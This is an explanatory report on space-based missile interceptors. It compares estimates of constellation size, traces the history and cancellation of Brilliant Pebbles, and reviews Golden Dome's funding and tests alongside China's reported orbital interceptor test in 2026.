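Published estimates of constellation size range from about a hundred interceptors to tens of thousands. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attack and about how many seconds an interceptor has to reach its target.

At the low end, Canavan calculates that 100 to 150 interceptors could cover a single launch by a country such as North Korea. He assumes that the missile burns for 250 seconds and that the interceptor flies at 6 km/s and has a dry mass of 4 kg, whereas Wright estimates 30 kg for the kill vehicle alone. Canavan's count looks low even on his own assumptions. His formula divides the Earth's surface area by the area one interceptor can cover, which gives about 200 interceptors with the 900 km reach he states for one design.

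Older official studies produced higher estimates. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), the National Academies' 2012 study estimated hundreds to several thousand interceptors, and the American Physical Society's 2003 study called for many hundreds or thousands to provide even limited coverage. The Union itself put the requirement at several hundred for one slow liquid-fuel missile. C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) reports that the Congressional Budget Office drew on designs with 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors for a 2025 estimate.

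At the high end, *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) estimates that defending the continental United States would take 4,000 interceptors against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against ten, with one shot at each missile. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 estimate is 7,800 interceptors against ten missiles, with two shots at each, as quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute reached results generally similar to the budget office's, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

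The last column below divides the number of interceptors in each constellation by the number that must be in reach at once, which makes the estimates comparable. These ratios are this report's calculations.

| Estimate | Attack | Shots per missile | Interceptors in orbit | In orbit per interceptor in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canavan | 1 slow-burning ICBM | 1 | 100–150 | 100–150 |
| Wright, 500 km reach | 1 solid-fuel ICBM | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
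| Lamb | 10 solid-fuel ICBMs | 1 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Congressional Budget Office, in TWZ | 10 ICBMs | 2 | 7,800 | 390 |
| Stein and colleagues, North Korea | 4 ICBMs, 100 s burn | 1 | 5,646 | 1,410 |
| Stein and colleagues, China | 110 ICBMs, 190 s burn | 1 | 27,319 | 250 |
| Stein and colleagues, Russia | 34 Sarmat ICBMs | 1 | 2,646 | 78 |

Lamb and the budget office differ by a factor of ten on this measure. Lamb allows 30 seconds for a decision, so the interceptor leaves 75 seconds after the missile is launched. He notes that a missile fired from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds, which gives the interceptor 75 seconds to reach it. In that time, the American Physical Society's standard interceptor would have a reach of about 220 km, and covering the whole Earth with slightly overlapping circles of that radius would take about 4,100 satellites.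 This is a reconstruction, and Lamb may have reached his figure of 4,000 another way, but it shows that one can get his figure without unusual assumptions.

The budget office assumed longer windows, referring to a boost phase of three to five minutes, and sized its system for a regional adversary, the usual term for countries such as North Korea and Iran. It did not give a release time, so Stein and colleagues used their own model to estimate that it was about 15 seconds. If that is right, the 7,800 figure is very optimistic.

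But the inference by Stein and colleagues depends on how fast the interceptors are. By this report's arithmetic, if the constellation covers the whole Earth and needs 390 satellites to keep one in reach of a missile, each interceptor can travel about 650 km in time. Against a missile that burns for three minutes, a 4 km/s interceptor would have to leave about 20 seconds after the missile's launch to get that far, which is consistent with their inference. A 6 km/s interceptor could wait until about 70 seconds. The budget office may therefore have assumed either a very quick decision to fire or a fast, heavy interceptor.

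Lamb's timing seems more realistic than the budget office's for disarming a major power, because Russia and probably China have solid-fuel missiles that burn out in about three minutes, and the defense's operators would want some time to decide. The budget office expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the system it analyzed with their current forces.

The Sarmat figure is surprisingly small for a different reason. Stein and colleagues assume that Sarmat, the heavy liquid-fuel missile Russia is developing to replace the Voevoda, burns for 245 seconds, but they give interceptors another 100 seconds to reach it while it releases its warheads. They acknowledge that most of the warheads could escape in that time. If the interceptors had to arrive before the engines stopped, the same formula would give about 5,500 interceptors instead of 2,646.

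In 1990, Canavan and Teller allowed still more time, about 600 seconds, for the Voevoda to finish burning and release its warheads. Stein and colleagues checked this against a Russian space launcher built from the same missile, whose engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. Using 600 seconds in their Sarmat calculation, with the 6 km/s interceptors common in proposals of that period, would shrink the constellation from about 1,200 to 380. Much of the old optimism about small constellations may have come from the 600-second figure.

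### When a bigger salvo needs a bigger constellation

Each interceptor can be used only once. If ten missiles leave the same field within a few seconds, ten interceptors must be in reach of that field. Because the constellation is about equally dense all the way around the Earth, the rest of it must also be ten times as dense. This is why Lamb's estimate rises from 4,000 to 40,000. Wright's constellation grows from 2,000 to 10,000 if the defense wants at least five interceptors in reach everywhere. For each missile a rival adds to a salvo from a single field, the defender must add as many satellites as the absentee ratio, or several times that number if it wants several shots at each missile.

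The proportion holds only for missiles launched close together in place and time. If the attacker spreads its launches over ten minutes, the satellites that have fired move on and unused ones replace them. An interceptor with a reach of 280 km stays within range of a silo field for about 75 seconds, so a ten-minute attack would face roughly eight successive groups. To saturate the defense, a country has to launch nearly all its missiles at once, which requires good coordination but is well within what a major nuclear power would plan for.

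Distance between launch sites helps the defender in the same way. If two missile fields are more than two reaches apart, no interceptor can reach both, so a constellation big enough for one can handle both at the same time. Canavan worked out the extreme case, in which the Soviet Union launches 1,000 missiles at once from sites spread evenly over an area of 8,000 by 1,500 km. With interceptors flying at 6 km/s and a 300-second boost phase, the defender would need about 13,000 interceptors, or only 13 per missile. If all 1,000 missiles started from one place, the defender would need roughly 127,000 of the same interceptors, by this report's arithmetic with a 60-second delay before firing.

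This helps the defender much less against China's new silos, which stand in three fields, each no more than about 30 km in radius. Stein and colleagues size their constellation against China for the field at Hami, whose 110 silos are the most tightly packed. The field's radius adds only 25 km to a reach of 640 km, so an attack from there is almost as concentrated as one from a single point. The researchers point out that a constellation big enough for Hami gives similar coverage of every other place at the same latitudes or farther south.

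This is not quite enough for China, though. The field at Yumen is slightly less dense than Hami but has 120 silos, and the number of silos matters more than their density in the formula. Yumen alone would need about 29,000 interceptors instead of 27,319. The two fields are only about 400 km apart, so many of the interceptors in reach of one are in reach of the other, and each can be used only once. By this report's arithmetic, stopping a simultaneous launch from both with one shot per missile would require about 41,000 interceptors if China had filled all 230 silos.

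One shot per missile would fall far short of the standard for ending deterrence. Four shots per missile would be enough if 80 percent of shots hit and the misses were independent, but that would require about 165,000 interceptors in orbit. The total rises to roughly 400,000 if the defense takes 30 seconds to decide and the calculation also allows for the interceptor's acceleration and a hit 5 seconds before burnout. Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, had about 10,500 satellites when Stein and colleagues wrote.

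These totals are rough, and they leave out China's mobile missiles and submarines. Tilting the orbits to suit the Chinese fields might cut the totals by half or more, but a constellation confined to those latitudes could not reach Russia's heavy missiles, which are based as far north as 55 degrees. The totals are consistent with the estimate by the two MIT physicists in Defense One that a defense against a full Russian or Chinese attack would need hundreds of thousands of satellites.

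## Why were the Strategic Defense Initiative and Brilliant Pebbles never deployed?

American engineers understood the absentee problem before any of the hardware existed. In July 1960, engineers on the Pentagon's Project Defender, a survey of ways to stop missiles, concluded that a boost-phase defense would need many thousands of interceptors in orbit, with only a small fraction in position at any moment. They warned that the cost would depend heavily on the equipment's reliability and the enemy's response. Baucom (2004), a Pentagon missile defense historian, quotes their paper in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*. In 1961 the Air Force began its own program, BAMBI (Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept), to compete with the Army's ground-based Nike interceptors, but the program never put a weapon in orbit.

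With Brilliant Pebbles, the United States came closer to deploying a space-based missile defense than it had three decades earlier, but the program ended in 1993 before anyone had tried to hit a missile with it. Politicians were largely responsible for ending it, as its supporters have complained ever since. Those supporters also say the weapon would have worked, but nobody ever showed that.

### From the treaty to the garages

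According to a Department of Defense summary, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two fixed, land-based sites each for defending the capital or a field of ICBMs. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site, with at most 100 interceptors. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. The reasoning was that neither country would feel the need to keep adding missiles if the other could not shoot them down.

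In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research program that he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His military chiefs had just urged him to put more emphasis on missile defense. Analysts feared that the Soviet Union could soon cripple the American nuclear force in a first strike and still have enough weapons left to destroy American cities. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) started work in 1984. Lasers and other beam weapons were too immature and expensive for an early system, so SDIO concentrated on interceptors that collide with their targets. The Army demonstrated such a collision in 1984, and SDIO demonstrated one in space in 1986.

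The first design for an orbital layer, which the defense secretary approved in September 1987, used several hundred large satellites called garages, each holding ten interceptors. One Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a garage and all its interceptors. The design was also expensive. By April 1988 the cost estimate for the whole first phase, which included sensors and ground-based interceptors, had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion. SDIO cut it to $69.1 billion that October, partly by planning for fewer garages. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1990), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, found that errors had made this figure $2.1 billion too low and that optimistic assumptions had understated the cost by at least $5 billion.

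### One satellite, one interceptor

Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed replacing "garages", satellites that each held several interceptors, with interceptors that orbited separately. Each of these Brilliant Pebbles would have its own sensors and computer, and a protective shell called a life jacket. Once people on the ground had authorized an attack, a Pebble could choose a missile and steer into it without further orders, coordinating with its neighbors by radio or laser.

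An enemy would then have to shoot down thousands of small satellites instead of a few hundred large ones. The Pebbles would also rely less on the 18 tracking satellites in the existing plan, which General George Monahan, SDIO's director from 1989, called "fat, juicy targets". JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, supported this part of the argument. They expected independent Pebbles to choose targets less efficiently, but thought the extra interceptors needed to compensate would probably cost less than a central system to direct them.

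Wood planned to mass-produce the Pebbles from parts only a little more advanced than those in camcorders and scientific workstations. In 1988 he thought 7,000 would be a reasonable number, and that defending against even the worst imaginable attack would require no more than 100,000, which would cost $10 billion at $100,000 each. Later estimates collected by Baucom and by Stein and colleagues were much higher.

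| Date | Estimate, in dollars of the time | Price per Pebble |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Wood's hope for mass production | $100,000 |
| 1989 | Range of estimates in circulation | $250,000 to $1 million |
| 1990 | The designer's later claim | $1.1 to $1.4 million |
| 1991 | GAO, interceptor and lifejacket only | $540,000 |
| 1991 | GAO, adding facilities, management and fees | $1.4 million |
| 2001, in 1991 dollars | Henry Cooper, a former SDIO director, adding launch and 20 years of operation | $5.5 million |

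We calculated the last figure from Cooper's total of $11 billion for a constellation of 1,000 Pebbles and one replacement for each. Part of the increase in the table comes from including more items, but GAO estimated that the hardware alone would cost about five times Wood's original figure.

The claimed mass of a Pebble grew too. In 1988 Wood thought an effective Pebble could weigh 1.5 to 2.5 kg, a figure that probably left out propellant. The component masses in a 1989 paper he co-wrote add up to 34 to 49 kg for the complete satellite, more than half of it propellant. That is still at most about half of Wright's estimate for a fueled kill vehicle without its booster or lifejacket.

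### What the reviews and flight tests found

Several groups reviewed the design in 1989, mostly favorably. JASON and the Defense Science Board found no fundamental flaw. A team that played the Soviet side concluded that Pebbles faced only the countermeasures that other weapons in orbit faced. A cost review estimated that replacing the garages with Pebbles would reduce the price of the first phase to about $55 billion.

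JASON's endorsement came with serious reservations. The group questioned how well off-the-shelf parts would perform, noted that commercial electronics were not built to withstand nuclear explosions, and wanted more work on countermeasures. O'Dean Judd, the SDIO scientist who had helped set up the review, later told Baucom that the phrase "no show-stoppers" was included to keep the press from misreading the report as criticism.

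The reviewers were also judging a design and some of its parts rather than a working weapon. SDIO said in March 1989 that it had demonstrated all the technologies. A month later, the Los Angeles Times article *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* reported that early tests of the rockets had gone well but the sensors and computer were still being designed.

The first Brilliant Pebbles flight test, on August 25, 1990, was meant to show that a Pebble's sensors could find and follow a burning rocket. A small research rocket lifted the sensors, a computer and a steering system from Wallops Island, Virginia. This payload was supposed to separate from the rocket in space and watch its third stage. An explosive bolt fired too early, and the rocket's protective cover tore out the radio equipment as it came off. Ground controllers lost contact 81 seconds into the flight. The failure delayed the tests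 by ten months, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991).

A second flight with similar aims followed in April 1991. For the third, on October 22, 1992, SDIO put a 30 kg Pebble and a target on the same booster. The target was to fire its engine in space, and the Pebble was to accelerate to 2 km/s and come within 10 meters of the target. Pieces began falling off the booster after 17 seconds, probably because a nozzle had failed, and safety officers destroyed the booster at 55 seconds.

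Both failures happened in the launch equipment, so they are not evidence against the Pebble itself. But even a perfect series would not have shown whether a Pebble could hit a target, because none of the three flights included an attempt to do so. Martin Marietta and TRW, which were competing to build the final version, had scheduled their flight tests for 1994 and 1995, but the program ended first. SDIO did try to hit targets with ground-launched interceptors. One called ERIS hit a mock warhead in January 1991 but missed another in March 1992, and a different interceptor missed that June, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Missile Fails Intercept Test* reported.

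### The assumptions behind the predictions

GAO objected to the pace of the program well before the third flight. In 1990 it warned that the design of the whole system was still changing because of the Pebbles, and that deciding in 1993 to deploy the system would be "premature and fraught with high risk" (GAO). In a 1991 report, GAO pointed out that SDIO would be paying contractors to improve the Pebbles concept before Livermore had fully shown that it worked.

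The most detailed criticism came in GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), which examined how SDIO predicted the Pebbles' performance. No one had yet built and tested a complete interceptor, so the predictions came from computer simulations. In one simulation, which used data on 79 of the missiles Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, the Pebbles intercepted about 69. In others, they stopped most of a limited Soviet ICBM attack and almost two-thirds of the missiles launched from a submarine off the American coast.

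Many of these simulations assumed perfect communications and an 80 or 90 percent chance that each shot would destroy its target. Some contractors used 100 percent to find the best possible result. Contractors admitted that the true chance could be below 80 percent. The director of one SDIO study told GAO that his group's simulations assumed perfect detection, tracking and interception.

GAO showed how easily this could happen. If a successful shot depends on five steps that each work 90 percent of the time, all five work only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A shield meant to end deterrence would need many more shots at the lower rate. By this report's calculation, a 99.8 percent chance of stopping each missile takes three shots if each hits 90 percent of the time and seven if each hits 59 percent, assuming that misses are independent.

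Cooper, who then ran SDIO, replied that simulations were normal at this stage and that test data would gradually replace the assumptions. His reply was reasonable, and GAO made no recommendations, but the Pebbles' effectiveness was still a forecast when the program ended.

### A smaller goal

The government abandoned the goal of making missiles obsolete before it abandoned Brilliant Pebbles. In February 1990 President George H. W. Bush said that if the technology worked, "no war planner could be confident" of the result of a missile attack, which would strengthen deterrence rather than end it. In January 1991 he redirected the program toward defending against accidental launches and small attacks, under the name Global Protection Against Limited Strikes. According to Stein and colleagues, the first phase had called for 4,600 Pebbles. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant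 Pebbles Program* (1994) puts the earlier requirement at about 4,000 and the reduced one at about 1,000.

This report's rough calculation of what these constellations could have done against the Soviet Union's heaviest missiles uses Stein and colleagues' formula. It assumes a 245-second burn, a release time of 45 seconds and coverage up to 55.4 degrees of latitude, and it ignores the time interceptors need to accelerate.

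| Interceptor speed | In reach of one missile field, out of 4,600 | In reach, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km/s, the usual assumption at the time | about 50 | about 11 |
| 2 km/s, the speed planned for the 1992 test | 5 or 6 | 1 |

Fifty interceptors would allow one shot at each of the 34 silos at Dombarovsky, the larger of Russia's two current fields for such missiles, but not two. A later design might well have been faster than the 1992 test vehicle, but Stein and colleagues suspect that 6 km/s was optimistic. When Boeing began work in 1987, existing technology would have produced an interceptor capable of about 1 km/s, and engineers hoped for 2 km/s in a future prototype.

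### What ended the program

Technical failure explains little of the decision to end the program. The Inspector General found that the program was well managed and that the contractors' work was largely on schedule, and wrote that the decision did not reflect on the quality of the program's management.

Money mattered more, though the dispute was mainly about priorities. Brilliant Pebbles cost nearly $1.1 billion from October 1989 to November 1993. By then the country had spent over $30 billion on the whole Strategic Defense Initiative, according to GAO. At a Senate hearing in April 1992, Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, accused Cooper of planning to spend $2.6 billion on the Pebbles while neglecting the ground-based defense that Congress had asked for. Nunn did not argue that the Pebbles were unaffordable.

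Congress wanted missile defense to comply with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Iraq's missile attacks in the Gulf War had made missile defense more popular, and the Missile Defense Act of November 1991 called for a single treaty-compliant site by 1996. In the same law, Congress promised "robust funding" for research on Brilliant Pebbles but excluded it from the initial plan. SDIO officials acknowledged that full-scale development would require changing or abandoning the treaty. In fall 1992, Congress put treaty compliance first among its missile defense goals and cut the budget for space-based interceptors from $465 million to $300 million.

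The Soviet collapse probably made this easier. The Bush administration had already given the Pebbles a new mission, but they were no longer urgent. Few senators would have wanted to break a treaty with Moscow to guard against an attack that now seemed remote. In August 1992, Senator Carl Levin argued that the missile threat was less serious than people had believed and that Congress should stop spending so much on Pebbles research.

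Brilliant Pebbles was already being scaled back before President Clinton took office. In November 1992, SDIO announced that it would have to take the program off the path to deployment, and new contracts in January turned it into a technology demonstration. Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, downgraded it further in February 1993, and on December 1 the Pentagon ordered all work to stop. The Inspector General attributes the final decision mainly to Congress, which cut a $640 million request for 1994 to $35 million. Baucom gives the administration a larger part, because Aspin had already reduced the planned budget for that year to $75 million. Congress had been constraining the program for more than a year, mainly because of the ABM Treaty, when Clinton's officials ended it.

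### Was it a workable system?

High Frontier, which campaigns for missile defense in space, calls Brilliant Pebbles the only cost-effective concept of its era and accuses the Clinton administration of following "the wishes of the arms controllers". Cooper believed that, with full funding and no treaty, the first Pebbles could have been operating by 1996. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, a Heritage Foundation assessment, Peters (2026) blames inconsistent priorities and funding under both parties for how little missile defense the United States ended up with.

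Critics reply that supporters are treating a forecast as a result. Cooper's date assumed that five years of testing would go well, and Baucom's history, though favorable to the program, records no successful interception to support this. Some physicists also doubted at the time that the Pebbles would be cheaper than the Soviet response. Even if Cooper was right about the schedule, his planned system would have had about 1,000 interceptors, intended to stop limited attacks. Canceling it may have deprived the United States of a defense against a few missiles, but not of one that could have eliminated Moscow's second-strike capability.

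### What survived

Supporters' best evidence for the Pebbles came from Clementine, a lunar probe that the Pentagon and NASA launched in January 1994, a few weeks after the program ended. It carried cameras and sensors developed for the Pebbles. It took almost 1.8 million images of the Moon, flew one full orbit without help from the ground, and tested 23 lightweight technologies, all of which worked. Cooper later wrote that Clementine had proved nearly all the first-generation Pebble hardware in space.

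That seems fair for the sensors and electronics, but Clementine did not have to home in on anything. The part of its mission most like an interception was a planned flyby of the asteroid Geographos at 10.8 km/s and a distance of about 100 km. The probe never got there because a computer malfunction fired its thrusters for 11 minutes and used up the fuel. Clementine weighed 424 kg with propellant, roughly ten times the claimed mass of a Pebble, although a trip to the Moon needs propellant that an interceptor would not.

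Other parts of the work were used outside space-based defense. In 1994, Livermore test-flew a small rocket with propulsion parts that originated in the Pebbles program, according to *ASTRID Flight Test* (1994), an article in the laboratory's magazine, E&TR. CSIS, a Washington research center, lists Brilliant Pebbles among the ancestors of the kill vehicle on today's ground-based interceptors.

Orbital interceptors faced obstacles besides the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Livermore proposed reviving the technology in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, citing the growing missile threat from "rogue states". But the government then built today's ground-based homeland defense rather than orbital interceptors.

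The Missile Defense Agency planned a modest return to orbital weapons with NFIRE, a satellite that would fire a small projectile at an incoming warhead. Critics called it a stepping stone to space-based interceptors, and the agency removed the projectile. NFIRE flew from 2007 to 2015 with a missile-tracking sensor and a German laser communications terminal. It weighed 494 kg without an interceptor and cost about $65 million, whereas Wood had promised that a Pebble would weigh roughly 45 kg and cost about $1 million. A single experimental satellite costs more than one from a production line, but neither NFIRE nor Clementine came close to confirming Wood's figures.

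## What are the United States and China building now?

In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that put orbital interceptors back into American policy. The order called for the "development and deployment of proliferated space-based interceptors" (quoted by the Atlantic Council) to hit missiles in the boost phase. In military usage, "proliferated" means spread across many satellites.

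Trump presented the plan on May 20, 2025, under the name Golden Dome. The first official price was $175 billion, with completion in 2028. A year later, the price had risen to $185 billion and the completion date had moved to 2035, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The Pentagon says it has settled on a design but has not published it.

The $185 billion covers roughly the first ten years, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that its own version would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs Golden Dome, replied that the office had priced a larger system than his. If he is right, Golden Dome is probably even further from ending deterrence than the system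 the office analyzed.

Reuters reports a goal of hundreds or potentially thousands of interceptors. Under the budget office's favorable assumptions, keeping one interceptor within reach of a launch requires about 390 in orbit. By this report's calculation, 1,000 interceptors would therefore keep two or three within reach of any one missile field.

### Interceptors, if they are cheap enough

The Space Force wants its interceptors to be able to attack both ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons gliding through the upper atmosphere. In late 2025 and early 2026 it signed 20 agreements with 12 companies to develop prototypes. The companies include SpaceX and Northrop Grumman (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). The Space Force used a type of contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules, partly to keep several designs in competition.

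Together the agreements could be worth up to $3.2 billion, less than 2 percent of Golden Dome's official price. They pay for prototypes rather than a constellation.

Guetlein, who is in charge of the program, told lawmakers in spring 2026 that nobody yet knew whether boost-phase interception was possible at scale and at an affordable price. "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production," he said, as MeriTalk reported. His statement substantially qualifies the executive order, which mandated deployment.

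One alternative he has mentioned is a midcourse interceptor, but that would bring back the problem of telling warheads from decoys.

### What the American tests showed

The interceptor companies and the Golden Dome office ran separate tests in 2026. On August 11, Guetlein announced that the companies had completed their first key tests. These took place on the ground and, according to Mullick, included sending sensor data to the interceptor systems and trying out spacecraft propulsion.

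An interceptor needs both of these, but they are among the easier parts of the job. The tests that officials have described did not include the final step of homing in on a missile while its engine is still burning.

The next step is to show that the hardware works in space. Northrop Grumman plans to demonstrate it in orbit in 2027 with Apex Space, a satellite maker. The company says it is building on more than $1 billion of company-led investment. The Space Force wants to demonstrate an initial capability, connected to the rest of Golden Dome, by 2028.

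No American test of an interceptor in orbit was publicly known as of December 4, 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*), though there could have been a secret one. On December 5, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States had tested weapons in space but declined to say what kind.

The Golden Dome office's own tests were of command and control, the software and communications that connect sensors to weapons. One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said the purpose was to check the software and new links between sensors and "shooters", according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He doesn't mention orbital interceptors in the article.

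The office's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, later said that the command system had "passed with flying colors". In December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a "live fire event" had demonstrated key parts of it. He didn't say what was fired or what the target was.

Tests like these matter because a network failure is a shared fault that extra interceptors cannot make up for. But a few successes, with almost no published results, cannot show that such failures are rare enough for a shield against a major power.

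The Pentagon wants Golden Dome to reach "initial operational capability" by the summer of 2028. It might do so without any interceptors in orbit, by connecting existing ground-based weapons to new sensors and software. According to the Atlantic Council's analysis, technology demonstrations and upgrades to current systems are achievable by then, but a newly deployed homeland defense almost certainly is not.

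### The argument over money in Congress

In 2025, Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion outside the annual spending bills through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Holmes said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that the program had committed all of that money by November 2026.

For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested only $398 million for Golden Dome in ordinary appropriations and $17.1 billion through reconciliation. This was risky because Congress would have to pass a second reconciliation bill. Senators who write the spending bills already had doubts in June, according to *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026). By August, Guetlein was publicly warning that the program could collapse without the money. The previous year, the Pentagon had forbidden officials to talk about Golden Dome,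 according to *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bill in November. Its figures compare with the request as follows.

| Fiscal 2027 funding for Golden Dome | Pentagon request | Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appropriations | $0.4 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Reconciliation | $17.1 billion | none |
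| Total | $17.5 billion | $9.8 billion |

The Republican-led committee said it supported Golden Dome but objected to how the Pentagon was paying for it. It wanted to move the money from a special Golden Dome fund into two existing budget lines. It also asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law, after noting the large gap between the program's figures and the budget office's.

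Spending $185 billion over ten years averages $18.5 billion a year, about twice the Senate figure. A program can spend less in its early years and more later, so the lower figure would not necessarily end Golden Dome, but it would make the 2028 goal harder to meet.

The bill was still a draft in late November, and the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that limits new spending until Congress passes a regular spending bill. The White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

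Holmes said that the program was "not concerned" about the stopgap because it could still use its 2025 money. But in December, Meink said that Golden Dome's funding took up most of his time and was his biggest worry.

Political support for Golden Dome may be harder to secure after Trump's party suffered heavy losses in the November midterm elections. Sarah Elfreth, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said in December that the program was more of a priority for the administration than for the committee's members (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). Congress previously cut off Brilliant Pebbles even though its prototypes had flown.

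### China's test in October 2026

Most of what the public knows about China's test comes from anonymous sources. Reuters broke the story on December 1, and The Straits Times ran its report as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). Four sources said that China had tested a weapon in late October, a few hundred kilometers above the Earth, and one described a system that could attack another satellite with a missile or projectile. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) cited two sources for the same event. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported that a Pentagon official confirmed the department knew of a "recent space weapon test" but did not describe it.

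Three days later, Reuters cited three people who said that China had launched a missile from Earth and tried to intercept it in flight with a projectile fired from a satellite. It was the first publicly known attempt of its kind by any country.

The satellite is called Shiyan-33. China launched it from the Jiuquan space center on March 27, 2026, and state media said it was for experiments on the space environment. Reuters compares it in size to an SUV.

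Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit, and Reuters could not determine that, where the missile came from or where it ended up. Two of the agency's first sources said the test left no debris field dangerous to other spacecraft. That is consistent with either a hit or a miss, because most of the pieces of a missile destroyed on its way up or down would fall back to Earth.

On December 5 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, became the first US official to discuss the test publicly by name. He told a defense forum in California that he had seen China use a "space-based payload for integrated air and missile defense" and try to hide it by launching a surface-to-air missile at the same time. He said China's brazenness surprised him, though the capability did not. His remarks appear in The Korea Herald's *China's test lifts veil on space warfare* (2026),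 another Reuters story.

His account doesn't fully match the earlier one. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, points out that the ground-launched missile may have been the target or only cover. If it was cover, it is unclear what the satellite was shooting at. If the target was a surface-to-air missile, it was probably much smaller than an ICBM and flew quite differently from one.

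The i24NEWS headline *China used space weapon to intercept missile for first time* (2026) implies a successful interception, but neither Paparo's published remarks nor Reuters' sources support that.

China has not acknowledged the test. Its embassy in Washington said it wasn't aware of one, declined to say whether China has weapons in space, and repeated that China opposes putting them there.

### What the tracking companies saw

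Commercial trackers had not noticed the test when it happened. After the first Reuters report, they went back through their records.

LeoLabs, which tracks satellites by radar, found that Shiyan-33 had made a series of small altitude changes around the time of the test. The company told Novelly it had seen "minor indications" of unusual behavior on September 2 and October 27. It said the satellite might have released something in that period, but LeoLabs did not have enough evidence to establish a clear link to the reported test.

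Independent observers noticed that Shiyan-33's path lined up with a reported missile test from the Taiyuan launch center on October 31, four days after the second of LeoLabs' anomalies. Nobody has confirmed that the test was related to the satellite.

Vantor, an American imaging company, photographed Shiyan-33 from about 50 km away on August 23 and again on November 10. The pictures show a satellite about 10 meters across, including its solar panels, with thrusters that swivel. Vantor also identified a launch adapter ring, which normally attaches a satellite to its rocket. Trevithick sees no clear sign of a launcher in the pictures, and no payload on the ring in those from August, taken before the test. But he adds that an interceptor built for use in a vacuum doesn't have to look like a missile.

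HEO, an Australian company with its own pictures of the satellite, noticed protrusions that consistently point in its direction of travel. Vantor has seen ribs along one side but doesn't know what they are for.

This evidence is consistent with either a weapon or an experimental satellite that maneuvers well. Vantor had a commercial reason to publicize its pictures, because it released more of them on December 8 to launch software that flags unusual satellite behavior. Some experts still wanted more proof that the test had happened (Stanciuc, 2026, *US admiral says ‘the veil on space-based weapons has been removed’*). A test of some kind very probably took place, since a named admiral and the Pentagon both confirmed it, but it is much less certain what the satellite fired at.

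### How far one shot is from a constellation

If Reuters' sources are right, China has tried to hit a missile from orbit, which the United States never did with Brilliant Pebbles. Two of the sources thought even a miss would have given China valuable data. Meink says the United States is still ahead of China in orbital interceptors but has given no details.

But a test avoids most of the difficulties a defender would face in war. China could time the missile's launch for when Shiyan-33 was passing overhead, and it knew the missile's path in advance.

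The test may not have involved the boost phase either. Reuters says only that China tried to intercept the missile "mid-flight". If the engines had already stopped, the projectile may have had much more time to reach its target, and the test would reveal little about whether China could stop an American missile before it released its warheads.

Even a confirmed hit would be weak evidence that the weapon is reliable. A weapon that hits only 5 percent of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting in its first test, so a single success cannot rule out a hit rate as low as 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It also would not show how well the weapon works against decoys or a hundred missiles at once.

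Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that China would "run into the same problems" as Golden Dome and would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors" to cover the whole Earth. China may not be planning anything so large. US officials also see the weapon as a threat to American satellites, and a country could want a few dozen to attack satellites without intending to build a missile shield.

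The United States says it wants a constellation, and it is launching satellites much faster than it used to. Meink said it would launch more than 200 in the last three months of 2026, about half as many as it launched in the previous ten years. At that pace, by this report's arithmetic, it would take nearly ten years to launch the 7,800 interceptors that the budget office thinks are necessary to stop ten missiles.

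## What would a constellation cost, and how much does cheap launch save?

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would take 7,800 orbiting interceptors to stop ten missiles launched together. In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), it estimated that this orbital layer would account for about 60 percent of the $1.2 trillion cost of a national shield. Nearly all of the layer's cost would come from building the satellites and then building replacements every few years, with launch making up only a small part.

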